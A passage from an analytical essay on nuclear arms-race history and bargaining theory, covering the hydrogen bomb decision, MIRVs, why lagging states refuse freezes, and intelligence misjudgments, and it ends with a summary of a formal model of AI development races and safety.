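Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two members, proposed that the United States invite all nations to pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because a country would have to test a hydrogen bomb to be sure it worked, and other countries would very probably detect the test. If a country broke the pledge, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. The proposal relied on the United States noticing a violation and being able to survive it, not on the Soviet Union being trustworthy.

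Truman probably never considered Fermi and Rabi's idea. McGeorge Bundy, a later national security adviser, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and found no record that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to say more. The committee's scientists kept their advice secret, as the rules required, while supporters of the bomb lobbied the Pentagon, Congress and the White House. Oppenheimer had told a State Department colleague that any plan less binding than the 1946 proposal would cause too much argument inside the government to affect the decision.

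The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that a unilateral American decision not to develop it would not stop others from building it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when all three nodded, he replied, "we have no choice".

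Truman used the defensive version of unilateral-advantage reasoning. Bundy thinks that he decided correctly on the evidence he had, but that his advisers had given him too narrow a choice. The Joint Chiefs gave good reasons not to stop alone, but they did not show that a mutual test ban would fail. Such a ban would have let American scientists continue their theoretical work.

Considerable evidence suggests that the Soviet Union would not have matched American restraint. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students joined Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, well before Truman decided to pursue one. One student, Andrei Sakharov, became a leading designer of the Soviet bomb and later a dissident. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of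 weakness, and would have gone ahead either way.

His account is strong evidence against the majority's hope of setting an example. It is weaker evidence against the mutual pledge, which relied on detection, although a leader who suspected a trick might have refused that too. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted.

York estimated what the United States would have risked by holding back on the hydrogen bomb while the Soviet Union continued. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States, alarmed by a smaller Soviet test in 1953, starts a crash programme and succeeds between September 1955 and April 1956. York thought the Soviet Union would more likely have needed until 1957 or 1958 without an American success to show that the weapon was possible. In the meantime the United States would have had far more atomic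 bombs than the Soviet Union, including one with a yield of 500 kilotons. Bundy found this technically convincing but thought no president could have avoided severe political damage if the United States had held back alone and the Soviet Union had then appeared to move ahead.

### The first test, 1952

By early 1952 American scientists had a promising design for a hydrogen bomb and planned to test it that autumn. Vannevar Bush thought the months before the test were the last chance to stop the weapon, since a successful test would prove that it could work. He sat with Oppenheimer on a new State Department panel on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record him suggesting in May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. He presented this only as an example of how to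 find out, without sending inspectors, whether Moscow kept its word.

John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that a deal without inspection would weaken the American argument that disclosure and verification had to come first. The government had taken that position to guard against a secret Soviet bomb, and Ferguson used it to oppose a limit that did not need inspectors.

The panel recommended postponing the hydrogen bomb test. Its members argued that a success would push the Soviet Union to work harder, and that hydrogen bombs might help it more than the United States. The United States and its allies had more targets suited to such a large bomb, and the Soviet Union could get more destructive power from its smaller supply of bomb material. The panel thought the American lead in atomic bombs made it safe to wait.

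Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, gave Acheson the case against a ban. He thought the Soviet Union would use it to catch up and then test first. He also doubted that detection from outside would always be good enough, and hoped that an American hydrogen bomb would frighten Moscow into accepting disarmament.

Nitze's first objection applies to many bans, but it was weaker for this one. The General Advisory Committee had warned that a country might need many tests to develop a usable design. The United States would probably have detected the first Soviet test in time to respond, and its own theoretical work would have continued. Acheson and Robert Lovett, by then Secretary of Defense, nevertheless dismissed the panel's proposal in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. The United States carried out the test on 1 November 1952, releasing about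 as much energy as ten million tons of TNT, and no disarmament agreement followed.

### Multiple warheads, 1969 to 1972

By the late 1960s the United States was ahead in MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) describes them as a cheap way to double or triple the number of warheads on a missile force that the United States had stopped enlarging. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968.

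MIRVs also make it more attractive to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left. If each carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and still has 333. Each country then has to worry about losing its silos if it waits.

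The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had warned earlier that year that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". In March 1970 President Nixon asked officials to prepare four negotiating positions. Only one of them banned MIRVs, according to *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*.

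Both sides eventually offered a ban. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written to explain the resulting agreements, describe the two offers:

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Ban | No limit |
| Production | No limit | Ban |
| Deployment | Ban | Ban |
| On-site inspection | Required | Refused |
| Effect on the US | Keeps a tested design and can stockpile warheads | Stops production and cannot check Soviet factories |
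| Effect on the USSR | Cannot test a design of its own | Can test until it catches up |

The American proposal would have banned tests of MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads, but not their production. A member of the American delegation told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that Moscow could not accept these terms because the United States could have legally built up thousands of MIRVs while the Soviet Union could not even test one. The delegation asked for permission to add a production ban, and the White House refused. The Soviet Union offered to ban production but allow tests. The United States could not have checked compliance with that ban, because production is much harder to observe from outside than missile tests.

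Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, seems to have understood what both sides were doing. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes the Soviet ambassador's memoirs in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). According to the ambassador, Kissinger joked that the Soviets were very smart to propose banning something only the Americans had. The ambassador also thought the Americans had demanded on-site inspection because they knew Moscow would refuse it.

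In December 1970 a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy recommended combining the offers into a ban on testing, production and deployment. It had concluded that on-site inspection would add little confidence, and pointed out that the United States had never offered a test ban without it. The committee feared that Soviet MIRVs would endanger America's land-based missiles and force the country to spend tens of billions of dollars on replacements. It saw the American lead as a reason to seek a ban quickly, because Soviet testing seemed to be just beginning and a ban would have held the Soviet Union at a primitive level.

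Kissinger (1970) replied that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" and had given no sign of serious interest, though he promised to study the question again. But the delegation member recalled senior Soviet officials telling him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even with the Americans ahead. The combined offer never reached the Soviet government, so neither view can be confirmed.

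The administration had other reasons to keep MIRVs. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress would not pay for many new American ones. Krepon's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) quotes Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, who later called MIRVs the only feasible response. MIRVs would also help American missiles get past Soviet missile defences. The United States was ahead in warhead technology but behind in missile production, so a ban on MIRVs alone would have taken away only the American lead.

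That justification became weaker in 1972, when the two sides signed agreements that limited missile defences and capped missile launchers but did not restrict MIRVs. Nixon's staff calculated that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet missiles about 3,700. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

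Kissinger said in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". He told the Senate in 1979 that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs, and wrote in a 1983 Time article, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, that they had doomed the SALT approach. William Hyland, who had worked for him, thought the decision on MIRVs had harmed American security but doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have won over both the Pentagon and Moscow.

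Kieninger attributes the decision to misjudging how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. Krepon is less forgiving, because Kissinger had warned Nixon in July 1970 that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. The two accounts are compatible if Kissinger foresaw the danger but expected it to come later than it did. He wrote in 1983 that he had doubted Soviet missiles could become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future.

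### How long the leads lasted

In all three cases the Soviet Union caught up within about four years.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | First test, July 1945 | First test, August 1949 | About 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | First full test, November 1952 | First full test, November 1955 | About 3 years |
| MIRVs | First deployment, 1970 | First deployment, 1974 | About 4 years |

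Some accounts put the American lead in hydrogen bombs at only nine months, because the Soviet Union exploded a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953. York did not count that device as a full hydrogen bomb. It was probably less powerful than the largest American atomic bomb, and it could not be scaled up as a full hydrogen bomb could.

The American lead in the number of nuclear weapons lasted well beyond the first Soviet test. Nixon recalled that the United States had a ten-to-one superiority during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and he believed this had settled the outcome. If he was right, the United States was still benefiting in 1962 from having built the weapon first and then produced it faster. But he was also explaining why he wanted to regain that superiority, and the Soviet Union had largely closed the gap by the time he took office.

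The United States could extend its lead by moving to a new weapon, but the Soviet Union sometimes gained more from that weapon in the end. Bush and Oppenheimer's panel had expected this of the hydrogen bomb. It happened more clearly with MIRVs, because large Soviet missiles could carry more or heavier warheads. According to a Defense Department history of the 1970s, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

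## Why the side that is behind refuses a freeze

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a secret decree that made an atomic bomb a top priority of the Soviet state. The decree (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945) set up a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, to find uranium at home and abroad, build the plants and produce the bomb. Beria also took charge of spying on foreign atomic projects.

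The Soviet project had been small until then. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian says that Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, asked for only about 400 more people in May 1945. The war had devastated the country, and in August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium. Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about a third of them mining uranium in eastern Europe.

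According to Holloway, Stalin wanted to build the bomb as fast as possible and, in the meantime, to deny the United States any diplomatic benefit from its monopoly. He did not expect an American attack soon, but he expected another great war in 20 or 30 years. A leader with that outlook could tolerate a few years of inferiority more easily than lasting inferiority. The American plan of 1946 would have stopped the Soviet programme while the United States still had bombs, so its early stages would have worked much like a freeze for Moscow.

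Forty years after rejecting the Baruch Plan at the United Nations, Andrei Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb project, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would keep the American bomb. This is a late recollection, but the decree supports it, since Stalin signed the decree ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

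It is less clear whether Stalin wanted a bomb regardless of what the Americans did or because he expected them to keep theirs. Holloway leans towards the first view and thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had told him about the American one in advance. Soviet diplomats based their arguments on the second. A draft directive of November 1948, nine months before the first Soviet test, instructed them to treat quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

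### What a freeze costs the follower

An invented example shows when refusing a freeze makes sense. Two states compete for a prize, such as influence over a region, that is worth 100 a year for ten years. Each state's share reflects its strength. The state that is behind now gets 30 a year, but if it keeps racing, it will catch up after five years and get 50 a year. Racing costs each side 8 a year.

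| | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Share in years 1 to 5, no deal | 30 a year | 70 a year |
| Share in years 6 to 10, no deal | 50 a year | 50 a year |
| Cost of racing for ten years | 80 | 80 |
| Total with no deal | 320 | 520 |
| Total with a freeze at today's shares | 300 | 700 |
| Total if the follower gets a steady 40 | 400 | 600 |

Under a freeze, the follower would save 80 in racing costs but lose 100 in later gains, so it refuses. The leader would gain 180 from the same freeze and may find the refusal unreasonable.

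A deal that gives the follower a steady share of 32 to 48 a year would still leave neither side worse off than racing. The follower needs at least 32 a year to match its no-deal total of 320, and the leader can give up as much as 48 a year before its total falls below the 520 it would get without a deal.

The range of shares both sides would accept depends on how much the race costs. If it cost each side 12 a year, the follower's total without a deal would fall to 280, and it would accept even the freeze at 30. If racing cost almost nothing, only a share very close to 40 would suit both. Weisiger thinks today's great powers show little interest in arms control largely because their leaders don't expect to lose much by failing to agree. They also hope to trade an agreement for concessions in other disputes, which makes it harder to find a share that suits both sides.

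The follower's choice also depends on how long it expects the prize to last and whether it expects to gain ground. If the prize lasted only eight years, racing would bring the follower 236 and a freeze 240, so it would take the freeze. The longer the future a government plans for, the more it loses by staying behind. If the follower instead expected to slip from 30 to 20 after five years, racing would bring it only 170, while a freeze at today's shares would bring it 300. The leader would also prefer that freeze, which would bring it 700, compared with 670 from racing.

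### Why a better offer can still fail

Suppose the leader offers 36 a year if both sides stop racing. If the leader pays for all ten years, the follower gets 360 and is better off than with no deal. But after two years the leader could cut the payment to 30. The follower could restart its programme, but it would again need five years to catch up. Racing for the remaining eight years would cost it 64 and bring in an extra 20 a year for only the last three, or 60 in total, so it would do better to accept the cut, and the leader would know this. The follower would end up with 312, less than the 320 it would get by racing from the start, so it turns the offer down.

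Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer an enforceable deal to the race, but one of them will later have a reason to break the deal, and no court can stop it.

The leader can avoid the problem here by paying more at the start, while the follower's threat to restart is still believable. If the leader pays 45 in the first year, 40 in the second and 30 after that, the follower gets 325 and never gains by restarting. This works only if the follower can restart quickly. If the deal also required the follower to dismantle its laboratories and plants, the leader would have little reason to make the second large payment.

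No division works if a temporary lead could let one side take everything. Suppose a deal divides 100 a year for ten years, with 60 going to the leader and 40 to the follower, but a state that races alone for the first five years can take all 100 in each of the last five. A leader that keeps to the deal gets 600, while one that races in secret gets 760 after subtracting the 40 it spends on racing. To remove the temptation to cheat, the deal would have to give the leader at least 92 a year. The follower faces the same temptation and would also need 92, but there is only 100 to divide. Such a deal could work only if the parties made sure that neither could race alone for five years.

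### When the leader fears the follower's rise

The leader has reason to distrust the follower too. Once the follower has caught up, it can demand more, whatever it promised when it was weak. James Fearon used this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. In his model, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" more than a later attack. His example is Germany in 1914. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Germany and Austria could not have held a stronger Russia to that promise.

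In Fearon's model the rising state's chance of winning a war goes from p₁ today to p₂ in the next period and then stays there. The rising state can hand over the whole of today's prize to keep the peace, but it cannot promise to be generous later. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is its cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period compared with this one. Put simply, it attacks if its expected decline is too large relative to what a war would cost it.

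Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a more general condition that covers several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ is what the rising state could secure by force at a given time, M₂ is what the declining state could secure by force, and B is the value of everything they have to divide. The left side is the rising state's gain in strength from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets what it could win by fighting. A deal fails when this shift in power is larger than the surplus.

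Under Powell's condition, if states care a great deal about the future and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half the prize or more, no jump is large enough to make it fight. Nuclear weapons can therefore make war more likely or less likely, because a first bomb can shift power suddenly, but a war between states that already have many bombs would destroy almost everything worth dividing.

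The pace at which power shifts also matters. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each gain shifts the balance only slightly, the stronger side takes a series of small concessions and the two never fight. Fighting starts when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, would change the balance abruptly.

A follower may therefore accept limits to avoid being attacked. Fearon points out that a rising state can have an incentive to limit the sources of its own new strength. Spaniel (2019) applied this idea to nuclear programmes and found three situations in which a state chooses not to build:

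- It believes that its rival would attack first.
- A bomb costs more than it is worth.
- It could profitably build, but its rival pays it not to, and would lose the benefit by stopping the payments.

In the third case, the state's ability to resume building enforces the deal. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), a summary of a talk on the same theory, adds that a state may refuse such payments and build now if it expects to lose the ability to build later.

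### China and the test ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963 banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China, then about a year from its first test, refused to sign. Its government called the treaty a fraud that would consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty applied the same rule to every country but constrained China more than the United States. The United States had already carried out about 300 tests and could continue underground. China had not yet tested a bomb and did not manage an underground test until 1969. Signing would have kept it from testing for years, and nobody offered it anything comparable in return. The Soviet Union had once promised China a sample bomb but had withdrawn its help in 1959.

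The threat of attack was too weak to replace an offer. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and on 16 October China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere.

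Chinese leaders had other motives too. American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons against China in the 1950s, and China could no longer rely on Soviet protection. These fears would have made any freeze harder to accept, even with generous payments. China did propose that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons, but like the Soviet position of 1946, this required little sacrifice, since China had none to destroy.

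China got better terms by building its weapons first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so China could keep its arsenal when it joined in 1992. In 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, two months after the last of its own 45 tests. China gained by waiting, but this does not prove that its leaders planned it, because they could not have known about the 1967 cut-off when they rejected the 1963 test ban.

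### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

India signed the 1963 test ban within days, but five years later it objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, had acquired a bomb. The treaty would have let China keep its nuclear weapons while obliging India never to have any.

Indian diplomats argued that countries without the bomb should not have to renounce it while those with it went on making more. They wanted the nuclear states to stop production and begin reducing their arsenals. The final text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty required only that these states negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. By signing, India would have immediately given up the option of building a bomb in exchange for a promise it could not enforce.

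India also faced a threat from China, which a two-sided model leaves out. Even generous terms from the United States and the Soviet Union could not have removed the Chinese bomb. Neither superpower would give a guarantee of protection that India considered reliable, and India did not want to give up its independence by joining an alliance.

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which it described as peaceful, and tested weapons in May 1998. The 1998 tests fit the idea that a state may build weapons because it is about to lose the chance. In 1996, over India's objections, other countries had completed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests and could not take effect unless India ratified it. Indian officials saw this as pressure to give up the option of building nuclear weapons for good. Domestic politics also contributed, because the party that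 came to power in March 1998 had long favoured an Indian bomb.

India had refused to sign the treaty, and after its 1974 nuclear explosion, supplier countries restricted nuclear trade with it. They lifted the main restrictions in 2008, after India reached an agreement with the United States, and let India keep its weapons. India got better terms than the treaty had offered in 1968, but it waited more than thirty years for them and is still not a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

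### China's refusal to join nuclear limits

China argues that the nuclear caps on the United States and Russia should not apply to it because its forces are inferior in both number and quality. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, written before New START expired, describes this as a traditional Chinese argument. China wants the other two countries to make deep cuts first.

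New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, but the Chinese foreign ministry said that China's forces were not on the same level as those of the United States and Russia, and that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage.

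By estimates for early 2025, China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. A freeze at those numbers would have locked in an American advantage of about six to one. The Chinese arsenal has recently grown by about 100 warheads a year, and the US Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. A later freeze would therefore leave China less far behind, which is the usual reason for the weaker side to wait. At its recent pace, China's total would approach the old New START ceiling around 2035, although that ceiling covered only deployed warheads, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

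The Soviet Union made a similar choice when it refused the American freeze proposal of 1964. President Johnson had suggested freezing "the numbers and kinds" of strategic bombers and missiles, offensive and defensive, when the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles. He raised the idea again in a later message, saying that progress on a freeze could lead to significant reductions. Moscow kept building and by the end of the decade had overtaken the United States in land-based long-range missiles. In 1972 it accepted a cap on missile launchers that allowed it more than the United States.

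This precedent suggests that China might negotiate once it is closer to parity. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, disagrees in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He argues that China is building up to displace the United States as the leading power and will not limit the forces it needs to do so. If he is right, China's complaint about inferiority is only an excuse, and China will find another once it has caught up.

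China's current behaviour fits both explanations, because a country seeking either parity or superiority would refuse a freeze now. An offer that let China catch up would be a better test. The Quincy Institute recommends talks among the United States, Russia and China aimed at parity in specific warheads and delivery systems, which would let China build up to a common ceiling. If China refused equal limits, that would support Trachtenberg's view that it wants superiority. But such an offer would be hard for Washington to make. Trachtenberg also stresses the growing military cooperation between China and Russia, and with equal ceilings for all three countries, the United States would face a combined force twice the size of its own.

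### Followers that accepted limits

States that were behind have sometimes accepted limits. Between the world wars, Japan agreed to a smaller navy than Britain or the United States had, and most countries without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Others have made separate deals to stop in exchange for benefits.

In 1972 the Soviet Union accepted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, a field in which American technology was ahead. Trachtenberg argues that Moscow used the treaty to slow the United States down. He means this as a criticism of the treaty, but it also shows that a freeze can attract the side that is behind if that side expects to fall further behind.

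Spaniel calls deals that reward a state for not building nuclear weapons "butter-for-bombs" agreements. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements*, a blog post on his work, says many observers have overlooked these deals because they focus more on North Korea's failures than on quieter successes. Even the North Korean deal held for a time. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors and plant it could use to make plutonium for bombs, in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and the promise of two new power reactors.

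The plutonium freeze lasted about eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea restarted its reactor and tested a bomb in 2006. Both sides had broken promises by then. North Korea had looked for another route to a bomb, and the power reactors it had been promised were years behind schedule.

In 2015 Iran accepted tighter limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. It gave up most of its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and admitted more inspectors. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per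 cent, close to the level used in weapons.

Iran expanded its programme when the payments stopped, as Spaniel's theory predicts. But the prospect of that expansion had not kept the United States in the deal, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The Quincy Institute reports that sceptics now cite the withdrawal and the air strikes as reasons Russia and China would not trust an American commitment.

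## Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead

A government deciding whether to accept limits has to estimate how far ahead or behind it is, usually while its rival hides the evidence. In the invented example of two states dividing 100 a year for ten years, both knew that the follower would catch up after five years. Both would therefore have accepted any deal that gave the follower between 32 and 48 a year.

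Suppose instead that the leader expects to stay ahead for all ten years. It then expects a total of 620 without a deal, so it will not accept less than 62 a year. If the follower believes it will catch up after one year, it expects 400 without a deal and wants at least 40 a year. Together they want at least 102 a year, but only 100 is available, so the talks fail, even though a split of 60 and 40 would in fact have left both better off than racing. With these numbers, no deal is possible if the two estimates of the catch-up date differ by more than eight years.

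A leader can also mistakenly think it is behind. It will then object to a freeze for the same reasons a real follower would.

### The German atomic bomb

Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015) says that fear of a Nazi bomb first motivated both the American and the British atomic projects. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb, recalled that the scientists always worried about what Werner Heisenberg and his German colleagues were doing (IEER, *always the target*).

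By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued research but never built an industrial programme. The Americans, meanwhile, believed Germany was well ahead of them. The historian Vince Houghton gives 1944 as the year of the discovery that Germany would not have a bomb in time, while Preston (2017), a student thesis, describes the Allies as uncertain until shortly before the German surrender.

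Preston attributes the mistake to analysts assuming the worst as they read scraps of intelligence from many sources. The Allied scientists also knew how good the German physicists were and assumed that they would see the same possibilities. The Germans had misjudged the race too. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the American scientific intelligence mission to Germany, told the Senate that top German physicists had thought atomic weapons were "a hundred years away". TIME reported that they had believed the Allies were even further from success. Even so, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) still described Heisenberg as having been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

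In 1942, the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb made restraint seem reckless to people who might otherwise have favoured it, although there was no plan for international control at the time for it to defeat. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes his remark as an example of how uncertainty about a rival can speed up a dangerous project. The project continued after the fear of a German bomb had gone, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

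### Forecasting the first Soviet test

After the war the Americans made the opposite error and expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. The forecasts below come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and from Steury.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 1952 to 1955, with normal peacetime effort |
| October 1945 | Groves | 1950 to 1965, depending on effort and secrecy |
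| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965, if built in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | The CIA's predecessor | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

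The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive traces on 3 September. The CIA's analysts were so cut off from the detection work that on 20 September they repeated their estimate that the Soviets would probably not have a bomb until mid-1953 (Burr 2009). Truman announced the test three days later.

Groves had asked American industrialists what the Soviet Union could build. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that a DuPont official told Groves the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things", meaning the plutonium works at Hanford. A Union Carbide executive thought they would need at least ten years for a gas diffusion plant. DuPont's president estimated at least four or five years for a plant like Hanford, assuming they already had the basic plans. His estimate was close to the truth, because the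 first Soviet bomb used plutonium and Soviet spies had obtained many details of the American design. Houghton calls Groves's error mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way one's own side did.

Groves was right about many of the obstacles. Gordin points out that the uranium shortage and the ruined economy slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves overlooked Stalin's ability to force the whole economy to serve the project, however much the population suffered.

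The CIA's analysts also based their timetable on the American project, and they relied heavily on pre-war surveys that showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union. In January 1947 they received better evidence from a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany. The source reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Such pure calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal, and this amount could have yielded up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts calculated that the shipments implied two large reactors, but these would have needed more uranium than the analysts thought the Soviet Union had, so they trusted the surveys and discounted the calcium.

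Secrecy made these errors harder to correct. Groves was confident partly because his organisation had secretly bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and outsiders who did not know his argument could not question it. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough ore, but secrecy rules kept them from pressing the point. Gordin notes that the people with the most secret information tended to make the worst forecasts. Institutional interests also affected the forecasts. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which risked losing its importance, expected a longer wait.

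Many forecasters didn't specify what they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1948. Their agreement looked like evidence that the estimate was right, but they had reached it by different and sometimes contradictory reasoning.

Forecasts of a long American atomic monopoly weakened the case for international control. Groves persuaded Truman in early 1946 that the monopoly would last, and Baruch's team expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades without a deal. A correct forecast might have made the Americans more flexible, but it would not have removed Stalin's reasons for refusing. The Soviet test in 1949 proved the forecasts wrong, but the shock did not encourage restraint. Burr counts the test among the causes of NSC-68, which called for massive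 military spending.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

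Soviet secrecy had made it hard to check Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and the two main sources of the claim, Khrushchev and the U.S. Air Force, both had reasons to want Americans to believe it. Khrushchev hoped that if the United States thought it was hopelessly behind, it would give up the race and make concessions. The Air Force wanted missiles of its own. John F. Kennedy also campaigned on the supposed missile gap in the 1960 presidential election.

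A freeze in 1959 would have stopped both sides at a handful of missiles, but to Washington it would have looked like accepting inferiority. Moscow also had a reason to refuse inspectors, because they would have exposed its bluff about being ahead. The bluff backfired by helping to produce a real American lead. The United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, and in 1964 the Soviet Union refused a freeze that would have preserved the American lead.

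### Does better information make a race safer?

These cases suggest that accurate information would help, but in a formal model of AI development, it can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

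A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, so when e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by neglecting safety.

For two teams with e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
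|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

If each team knows only its own capability, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is also weak. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, however strong the two teams are. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams. A team that knows nothing, even about its own capability, can't tell whether taking risks would help it win.

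The result depends on enmity (e). With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when information is public.

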